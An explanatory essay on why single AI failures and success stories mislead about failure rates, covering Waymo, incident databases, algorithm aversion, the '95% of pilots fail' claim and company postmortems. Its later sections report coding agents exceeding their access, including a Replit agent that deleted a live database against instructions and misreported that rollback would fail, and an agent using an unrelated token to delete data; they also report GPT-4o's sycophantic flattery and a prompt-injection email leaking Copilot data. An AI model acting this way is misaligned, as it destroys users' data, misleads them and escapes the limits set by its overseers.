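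There is much less evidence on deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about one in their 50 million miles, and the chance of having none would have been about one in three. Waymo accepts that it still hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, and it groups them with serious injuries. Analysts in Quartz (2026) also note that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on the city streets where they operate, but it doesn't cover motorways or snow.

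### Which results carry over

Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" because AI Consult ran on GPT-4o and newer models are likely to reason better. But a better model won't necessarily help patients more. In a sample of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, experts rated about 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases. Where people ignore good advice, an organisation may gain more from changing how they work than from buying a better model. When the AI acts alone, as Waymo's does, every improvement or new fault in the software takes effect directly.

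The baseline differs between workplaces too. Penda already had regular audits and feedback. Before it used any language model, it introduced simple electronic reminders alongside other improvements, and the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. AI Consult therefore had less to improve at Penda than it might have at a less organised clinic. But such a clinic may also lack the electronic records and the coaching that made the tool work.

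One company's result doesn't apply to another company that sells something similar. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than that of human ride-hail drivers. The rate for Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, was much higher, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023.

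### Companies that publish are not a random sample

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data and no national rule requires them to. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which is possible for every company that files crash reports but doesn't show how often their vehicles crash. A company with poor results has good reason to keep its mileage private, so published figures probably make the industry look safer than it is.

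The same selection can make a useless AI look useful. If 40 retailers each test an AI that has no effect on mistakes, using the usual 5% significance level, then on average one will find significantly fewer mistakes with the AI and one will find significantly more. If the retailer that found fewer publishes a case study and the other 39 say nothing, readers will see a careful, honest report of an improvement that doesn't exist. Selection can also exaggerate the benefit of a useful AI, because the companies that happened to get the largest gains are the most likely to advertise them.

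Selection also affects which of a study's results get attention. The second Penda trial was designed to test whether an AI support tool changed patients' outcomes, and it found no significant difference. The University of Birmingham's press release reported this beneath the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The headline is accurate, but people who read only the headline won't learn the result for patients.

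When researchers announce a study in advance, outsiders can see what they planned to measure and notice if the results never appear. The second Penda trial was listed in a public registry, and a leading journal published it although its main result was not statistically significant. For driverless cars, Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its mileage by month and location. A retailer choosing a refund AI has no registry to consult, but it can ask the supplier for results from every customer that started a trial, including those that stopped using the product.

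## Why single failures mislead about the failure rate

Suppliers publicise their best results, and customers and journalists publicise the worst failures, so the refund desk's manager hears about a few unusual cases and almost nothing about the rest. People tend to infer too much from these unusual failures.

### Which failures become stories

People share failures that are strange, harmful or funny, and they rarely post about a refund that arrived on time. Suppose 10 of the refund AI's 1,000 monthly failures are bizarre, such as telling a widow that her late husband must request the refund himself. Suppose also that a bizarre failure has a 1 in 10 chance of going viral and an ordinary one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The AI would then cause about 1.1 viral posts a month, nearly all of them about the bizarre 1% of its failures. Staff who made 2,000 ordinary mistakes a month would cause about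 0.2, so the AI would get more than five times as many viral posts as the staff despite making half as many mistakes.

A viral post is still some evidence about the failure rate. To see how much, suppose instead that every failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going viral, and that the manager starts out thinking the AI is equally likely to have a failure rate of 2% or 4%. The chance of at least one viral post in a month is:

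- at 2% (1,000 failures): 1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%
- at 4% (2,000 failures): 1 − 0.999^2,000 = 86%

After a month with a viral post, the manager's probability that the rate is 4% should rise only from 50% to 58%, which is 86 ÷ (86 + 63). If the desk handled ten times as many requests, a viral post would be almost certain at either rate, so the manager would learn almost nothing about the rate from seeing one.

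### What the Air Canada case established

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for a partial refund. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

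In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The decision establishes that the chatbot gave a customer wrong information and that the airline was liable for it, but not how often the chatbot gave wrong answers. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. If the software gave everyone the same stored answer, every customer who asked that question got the wrong rule. If it generated a new answer each time, Moffatt's could have been the only wrong one in a thousand. The tribunal didn't need to know which was true, because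 the claim concerned one customer's loss.

The decision also doesn't show whether the airline's staff were any better than its chatbot. Moffatt phoned Air Canada before the return flight and asked about the fare, but the tribunal had no evidence that the representative said anything about claiming after travel.

The public learned of the mistake because Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a claim for C$880. Moffatt didn't accept the C$200 coupon Air Canada had offered. If other customers got the same wrong answer and took a coupon or gave up, they left no public record.

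### How incident databases collect reports

Several organisations collect incident reports, which are accounts of single failures or harms. Two of the main collections work very differently:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How it finds cases | People submit reports, and editors search for more | Software scans news in many languages |
| Who classifies them | Human editors | An AI system |
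| What it includes | Harms and near harms | Harms and plausible future harms |
| Size | Latest ID 1828 in mid-November 2026 | About 17,000 entries in September 2026 |

The slower, human process produces better records, but it favours English-language media and prominent cases, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses a much broader definition. Its September entries include a UN official's call for regulation and a study warning that people may come to depend on language models. Neither caused any harm, according to the monitor.

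The AI Incident Database is meant to help people learn from past failures, as similar records do in aviation, but it is a poor guide to how often those failures happen. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from 109 and 108 in the previous two quarters. Part of the increase came from Kosovo, because reports of manipulated election videos led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. The additions also included older incidents, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021 and an earthquake warning that failed in 2023. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

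Many of the entries involve people misusing AI, which isn't the kind of failure that matters to the refund desk. Of the 148, 64 concern scams, political influence operations or fake sexual images. In most of these, the AI probably did what its user wanted. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify the same database, tags 51% of reported incidents as intentionally caused. Intentional incidents matter to police and lawmakers, but they can't be used to estimate how often an AI misreads a refund policy.

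The same batch contains at least six entries about Waymo's driverless taxis. In one, a car entered a flooded road and the water swept it away. In another, a car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. In the comparisons described earlier, human drivers had several times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, but someone who read only these entries could easily conclude that the cars are more dangerous. The database has no matching list of human drivers who blocked ambulances that year. The entries are still worth reading because crash statistics don't include incidents like the blocked ambulance, and a developer could use the entries to write new tests.

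### More failures at a lower failure rate

Suppose the refund AI does well, and the retailer extends it to three more countries. The number of requests grows fourfold, and an upgrade halves the failure rate:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests a month | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 1% |
| Failures a month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures if staff decided the same requests | 2,000 | 8,000 |

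When use quadruples and the failure rate halves, the number of failures doubles (4 × ½ = 2). Complaints and viral posts will probably double too, although each customer is now half as likely to get a wrong decision. The total still matters to the manager, who has twice as many mistakes to correct.

An incident database adds a further complication, because someone has to notice and report each failure:

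reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and reported the same share of failures, the failure rate fell by about 22%. If they used it only 20% more, the rate rose by about 29%. Nobody has a count of all uses of AI, so the database can't show whether the rate rose or fell. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* gives adoption figures, such as 88% of organisations, but these don't measure how much each organisation uses AI. The share of failures reported may also have changed as journalists took more interest. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the counts rest on media reports, probably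 miss many incidents and change when editors add older cases.

News coverage can lead readers to confuse the number of incidents with the failure rate. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and passed the 2024 total in the first ten months of 2025. The article mentioned the spread of AI in the same paragraph, but a reader who remembers only the 50% may conclude that the systems are getting worse.

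The OECD reports, more reassuringly, that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But a failure rate should be measured against how much the systems are used. If journalists wrote more about AI companies' share prices, the proportion of AI news about incidents would fall even if no system became safer.

Surveys of organisations avoid some of these problems. According to Shadow AI Watch, which drew on Stanford's survey data, the share of organisations reporting at least one AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, however, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%, so incidents may have become more concentrated. We can't tell whether these organisations' failure rates rose without knowing how much more they used AI.

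### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

People who hear about a biased selection of failures could in principle allow for the bias. Psychological research suggests that they often don't.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the term in 1973. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names, with either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

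Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works well, since common things tend to be easy to remember. It misleads when examples are memorable for some other reason, such as being bizarre. A manager who can recall three chatbot disasters and no ordinary correct refund may overestimate the failure rate even after reading an audit.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) studied how people respond to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In five experiments, participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well MBA applicants would do on their course. Some first saw the results of a statistical model's forecasts, some saw the results of a person's, and others saw both or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

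Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. In one of the two forecasting tasks, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. These participants had watched a whole series of forecasts, so their mistake wasn't due to hearing only about failures. They seem to have judged the same evidence more harshly when it concerned an algorithm.

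### Evidence that people trust algorithms more

Other experiments found the opposite. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice. Participants moved their guess 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The researchers found this "algorithm appreciation" in several other tasks, including forecasting which songs would be popular. The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than other people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

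The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg's participants hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes. Benedikt Berger and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation. People relied equally on a human adviser and an algorithm when both were unfamiliar. A difference appeared once they had seen the advisers make mistakes, but it disappeared when the adviser visibly learned from those mistakes. The original finding therefore holds up much better as a claim about how people react to errors than as a claim that people dislike algorithms.

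How people learn about an algorithm's errors also affects how they judge it. In five experiments by Sangseok You and colleagues (2022), people mostly preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. A summary of the algorithm's past errors didn't weaken that preference, but a detailed breakdown did. So a manager who wants the board to judge the refund AI fairly might do better to present both failure rates, 2% and 4%, than to circulate a folder of individual mistakes.

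People may also forgive an algorithm while losing confidence in it. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) studied how consumers respond to brands after an algorithm causes harm. According to the American Marketing Association's summary, *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), people are more forgiving of marketing algorithms than of humans. This is compatible with Dietvorst's finding, because blaming a company for a past mistake is different from predicting the next one.

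Some people expect too much of AI from the start. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants overestimated how well AI agents would perform compared with themselves. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it wasn't. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are more inclined to use it, although most people predict the reverse. The refund desk's manager can't assume that everyone is biased in the same direction. A board that has never used the system may trust it too much, and staff who correct its mistakes every day may trust it too little.

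### When one system's failure counts against another

A story about one company's chatbot can also damage the reputation of other companies' chatbots. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) examined this in 13 studies of public services, such as benefits and law enforcement, with 3,724 participants. Participants learned that either an algorithm or a human official had made a mistake, then judged whether a different algorithm or official was likely to fail too. They generalised more from the algorithm's failure than from the person's. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than human beings are.

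A failure in one company's AI system sometimes does point to a problem in another's. If two retailers use the same model for refunds, a fault in it may affect both, whereas one clerk's misunderstanding rarely spreads to a clerk at another company. Even different language models can share mistakes, as the evidence on automated graders showed. But driverless taxis from Waymo and Cruise had very different early crash rates on the same city's streets. Before treating another company's failure as a warning, the manager would do well to find out whether the two systems share a model, a supplier or a source of data.

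### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Someone who can't add 7 and 5 probably can't do algebra either, so a mistake on an easy problem is strong evidence about a person's ability. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people apply the same reasoning to AI, a tendency the paper calls human projection.

In one study, people and ChatGPT 3.5 answered 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The study measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and the average person 67%. But the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT, and it did worse than people on the problems they found easy.

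Another 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance, and 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, predicted success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave human difficulty less weight for ChatGPT, but still too much, since the correct drop was close to zero. They then saw whether the person or ChatGPT had solved a different problem, and revised their predictions. A failure lowered their expectations more when the problem was easy, and a success raised them more when it was hard.

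The researchers also tested whether experience corrects the error. They selected one set of problems that people solved 78% of the time and another that they solved 23% of the time. ChatGPT solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or the AI, and saw the result each time. At the end they assigned ten problems of each type. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would get 14.4 of the 20 right on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people.

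When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it everything and 55% chose the best split, compared with 15% and 73% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". The groups were small (59 and 58 people), but the result suggests that a humanlike design encourages people to judge an AI by human standards.

A field experiment with Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice, produced similar results. Dreyfuss and Raux showed some of its failures to parents and expectant parents. Other parents had rated these answers as equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

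The less understandable failures reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. Of the participants who saw them, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable failures. Afterwards, 1.3% of the first group (only about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (only about 15) used Dewey. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and current models would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, so the figures don't apply to them. But people can make the same reasoning error about any AI whose mistakes differ from ours. A member of staff at the refund desk who refused a refund for a kettle photographed in pieces would seem incompetent. An AI could make that mistake and still handle complicated part returns better than the staff. The manager can check by comparing the AI with the staff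 on each kind of request in the audit sample.

### How success stories mislead

Judging from a single case can also make an AI look better than it is. ChatGPT passed an MBA exam, as Dreyfuss and Raux note, yet it miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Someone who had heard only about the exam might have trusted ChatGPT with simple clerical work.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) showed that such trust can lead to mistakes in an experiment with 758 management consultants. Those who used GPT-4 worked faster and did better work on tasks that suited it. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without AI.

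Demonstrations are selected too, because the supplier usually chooses the requests and rehearses them. Even on ten random requests, a refund AI with a 10% failure rate would have a 35% chance of getting them all right. Ten correct decisions would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. A perfect demonstration on chosen, rehearsed requests is weaker evidence still. The supplier can also record several attempts and show the best, which would hide the inconsistency of an agent like the desktop one described earlier.

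Testimonials come mostly from customers who kept the product, and their claims may be unchecked. The AI Incident Database has an entry on a KPMG report that allegedly included inaccurate case studies of AI agents and invented citations.

An organisation can mislead itself by judging an AI on its best pilot result. Suppose the retailer tries an AI in 20 regions, with 500 requests in each, and its true failure rate is 4% in every one. The regions will average 20 failures each, but the luckiest will probably have about 12, a rate of 2.4%. If the manager presents that region to the board as proof of what the AI can do, the failure rate will appear to rise to 4% when the other regions adopt the AI. The manager could also waste months copying the methods of the region's staff, who may have done nothing special. The manager should test the region again on new requests, as with a customer group that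 looks unusually bad.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

A statistic, like an anecdote, can lose its details as people repeat it. In August 2025, Estrada reported in Fortune's *MIT report* (2025) that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Investors took this as a verdict on AI as a whole and sold shares, according to another Fortune article, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), which added that this wasn't quite what the research had found.

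The figure that 95% of AI pilots fail came from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a report from Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. Zava (2026) tried to trace the figure in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*. The NANDA report drew on 52 interviews with executives and 153 survey responses collected at four industry conferences. The research ran from January to June 2025 and looked at results about six months after a pilot. The Fortune article, as quoted in beSpacific's *MIT report*, gave different numbers: 150 interviews and 350 employees.

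At least three different claims became attached to the same 5%:

| Where it appeared | What counted as success | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The report's summary | A measurable financial return | Organisations |
| The report's findings on specialised tools | Reaching production | Organisations |
| Fortune's article | Rapid growth in revenue | Pilot programmes |

The 95% failure rate in the second claim includes organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. In the report's own figures, 60% of organisations had investigated specialised AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into production. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore reached production, so on this measure 75% of pilots failed. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had gone on to use the tool, so 80% of pilots succeeded.

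The measure of success was also loose. The report counted a specialised tool as successful if users or executives said in interviews that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The researchers didn't check company accounts. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, couldn't find where the 95% came from and asked the researchers to publish the data or retract it. By September 2026, the report's original web address led to an overview page with a form for requesting a copy.

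The report has bigger weaknesses than its small sample. If the 52 organisations had been a random sample and 5% had succeeded, the 95% range would be about 2% to 15%, so most would still have failed. But the sample wasn't random, and the report warns that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties may differ from those that declined. Zava also points out that Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, which the report recommends. The six-month limit matters too, because a project that took a year to repay its costs would have counted as a failure.

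Within months, in October 2025, a survey linked to Wharton found the opposite, with about three in four business leaders seeing positive returns from AI. Both results depended on what people reported about their own organisations, and both could be accurate. A company whose leaders thought AI was saving staff time but had never measured its effect on profit could count as a success in one survey and a failure in the other.

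## When a single failure should change the decision

One report can't tell the manager how often the refund AI fails, but sometimes the manager should act without knowing that. A confirmed failure deserves a lot of weight in four situations:

- Someone had said it couldn't happen. Suppose the payment software is meant to block any refund larger than the original payment. One $400 refund on a $40 kettle proves that the block doesn't always work.
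- It is very severe. If the AI emails one customer's bank details to another, the retailer can't wait for the tens of thousands of checks needed to show that such leaks are rare.
- It has a cause that will repeat. If the AI can't read a certain kind of receipt, every customer who sends one may get the same wrong answer.
- It comes early, when the retailer has little other evidence.

### How much an early failure should count

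Suppose a catastrophe at the refund desk means the AI emails the whole customer file to a stranger. Before launch, the manager expects one catastrophe per 100,000 cases and gives that guess as much weight as data from 100,000 real cases.

A gamma-Poisson model combines the guess with experience. The Poisson distribution describes how many rare events occur at a given rate, and the gamma distribution describes the manager's uncertainty about that rate. If the guess is worth *a* catastrophes in *b* cases, and the desk then has *k* catastrophes in *n* real cases, the new estimate is:

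rate = (a + k) ÷ (b + n)

Here *a* is 1 and *b* is 100,000.

| What has happened | Calculation | Catastrophes per 100,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 1 ÷ 100,000 | 1.0 |
| One catastrophe in the first 5,000 cases | 2 ÷ 105,000 | 1.9 |
| No catastrophe in 2 million cases | 1 ÷ 2,100,000 | 0.05 |
| The first catastrophe, after 2 million cases | 2 ÷ 2,100,000 | 0.1 |

At 50,000 requests a month, the manager expects about one catastrophe a month after the early one, but only one every 21 months after the late one. Either catastrophe doubles the manager's previous estimate of the catastrophe rate. The late one matters less because the desk had already handled two million cases safely.

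The early estimate is still very rough, because under this model the manager can be 95% sure only that the rate is between 0.2 and 5.3 per 100,000. The result also depends on how much weight the manager gave the original guess. If the guess had counted as much as 10,000 cases, one catastrophe in the first 5,000 would raise the estimate to 7.3 per 100,000. If it had counted as much as a million cases, the estimate would rise only to 1.1. The manager should therefore write down the weight before launch, because afterwards it's easy to pick one that supports a decision already made.

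The formula also assumes a constant rate. If the retailer replaced the model last week, most of those two million safe cases came from a different system and should count for less.

### The GPT-4o update

A company can have plenty of data about a system but almost none about one of the ways it fails, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said the new version's behaviour felt "slightly off".

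OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

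None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how people used ChatGPT, and flattery could improve all of these measures. OpenAI had also started using the thumbs ratings to train the model, so the A/B test partly measured whether that training had worked. Testing more users would only have given a more precise measure of how much people liked the update. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the part of training that had limited sycophancy.

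The testers' comment was vague, but it was almost the only evidence OpenAI had about this failure. A few days' delay could have given OpenAI time to measure how often the failure occurred. Suppose the old version endorsed a user's bad plan 5% of the time and the new one 15%. By the sample-size formula for a staged rollout, about 140 test conversations with each version would have given OpenAI an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

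OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if testers' impressions are the only evidence and the A/B results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish known limitations with each update.

### Overlapping faults at Anthropic

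Users of Anthropic's Claude models have twice noticed a decline before the company's own tests reproduced it. In the 2025 case, three faults overlapped, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

| Fault | Main models and dates | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August to 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
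| Servers using Google's TPU chips had a wrong setting | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| A compiler, which translates code for the chips, had a bug | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks from late August | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word |

At its peak on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The first figure is a share of requests and the second is a share of users. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. In reality the messages weren't independent. Once a request reached the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too, so one user could get a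 long run of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing.

The fault's frequency also varied by supplier. It never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service, and it affected less than 0.0004% of those through Google's. A customer who tested the model through Google would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

The faults had different symptoms and affected different models at different times, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. InfoQ quotes Anthropic's description of "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the routing fault much more common. But the company had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes, and didn't immediately see the link.

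Anthropic's tests missed the decline in Claude's output quality partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Willison (2025) points out in *Anthropic* that privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs.

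The trouble with Claude Code in spring 2026 was similar. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and causes:

| Change | In effect | Why Anthropic didn't catch the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude reasoned less by default, to answer faster | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| The software was meant to clear old reasoning once after an hour's break, but cleared it at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | The bug affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
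| A new instruction limited messages between actions to 25 words | 16 to 20 April | The original tests showed no decline, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

The faults were hard to separate because they overlapped. When Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting on 7 April, the clearing bug was still making Claude forgetful and repetitive. Someone who checked whether complaints stopped that week might have wrongly decided that the reasoning setting had never been a problem. Anthropic doesn't say what share of users each change affected.

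Many users were angry about how Anthropic responded. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the charge that it hadn't been transparent. It later thanked users who sent specific examples its engineers could reproduce, and it promised broader tests for every change to the instructions and more gradual rollouts. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers use.

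The refund desk can spot such faults more easily by grouping the complaints in its log by version, date and type of request. Ten complaints about ten different things look like noise, but the manager should investigate if eight of them came from customers who resumed an old conversation.

### Databases that coding agents deleted

Some failures are severe enough to justify a change even if nobody can estimate how often they happen. Since 2025, several coding agents have deleted production databases, which hold the live data that a business runs on. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three cases, and Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, reports a fourth:

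| Case | What the agent did | What happened to the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a freeze on changes | The platform's rollback restored it |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Ran a command to remove infrastructure, using an outdated record of what was there | It came back a day later from a copy held by Amazon's support team |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a storage volume that held the database and its backups | The hosting company recovered it from separate backups |
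| A developer using Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Mistook the live database for a test one | Backups restored only part of it |

In the Replit case, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without approval. Fortune (2025) reported that it wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but it did, and he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive said the deletion "should never be possible". That one deletion showed that an instruction could not be relied on to stop the agent, and the company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

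A failure can disprove a claim of safety without causing harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, lists this as demonstrated rather than actual harm because nobody had documented harm to a customer. That distinction matters when counting harm, but a demonstration is enough to show that an attack is possible.

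The cause of the PocketOS deletion, which AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates to 24 April 2026, could easily recur. The agent ran into a login problem while working on a test system, found an access token (which works like a password) in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live volume. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The token worked on both test and live systems, and a single command could erase the data and its backups without confirmation.

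The hosting company, Railway, already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that commands sent directly by software had no such delay. Railway now applies the delay to both. This makes a mistaken deletion much less harmful, whether a person or an agent sends the command, so Railway didn't need to know how often agents make this mistake to justify the change.

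Railway could have made the change sooner. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to fix a fault used the same command and deleted the wrong volume. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that this was documented. The reply answered the customer's question, but nobody in the thread asked who else might make the same mistake.

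### Waymo and school buses

A good overall record doesn't make a repeatable fault acceptable. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but in autumn 2025 some of them drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

Waymo traced the cause to a software release that it deployed widely in mid-September, according to its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Its cars were already designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, so a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

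Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. The company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November without waiting for the next scheduled release, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that Waymo pointed to its low rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians when it announced the recall. But crash figures can't reveal a fault in how its cars respond to stopped school buses until a car hits someone. It is more useful to divide the number of violations by the number of times a Waymo car meets a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted an average of 1.5 violations a week. If Waymo's cars met 500 stopped buses a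 week there, the failure rate was 0.3%, but if they met only 30, it was 5%.

Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service around schools. In a letter of 20 November, the school district, Austin ISD (2025), listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not have received the update yet. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

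The district could test whether the update had worked. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, the chance of seeing none in two school weeks is about 5%, so two weeks without a violation would have been fairly good evidence of an improvement. But Education Week (2026) reported that the total had reached 23 by late January. Allowing for holidays, that's four more violations in about six school weeks, compared with about nine at the old rate. The update probably helped, but it didn't stop the violations.

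At least one of the later violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly on 12 January and asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The November update corrected the car's mistaken decision to move, so it couldn't have prevented this violation.

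Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which suggests that human drivers may not reliably stop for school buses either. But investigators looked at this stop because a Waymo car was involved, so it is weak evidence of how often people pass school buses.

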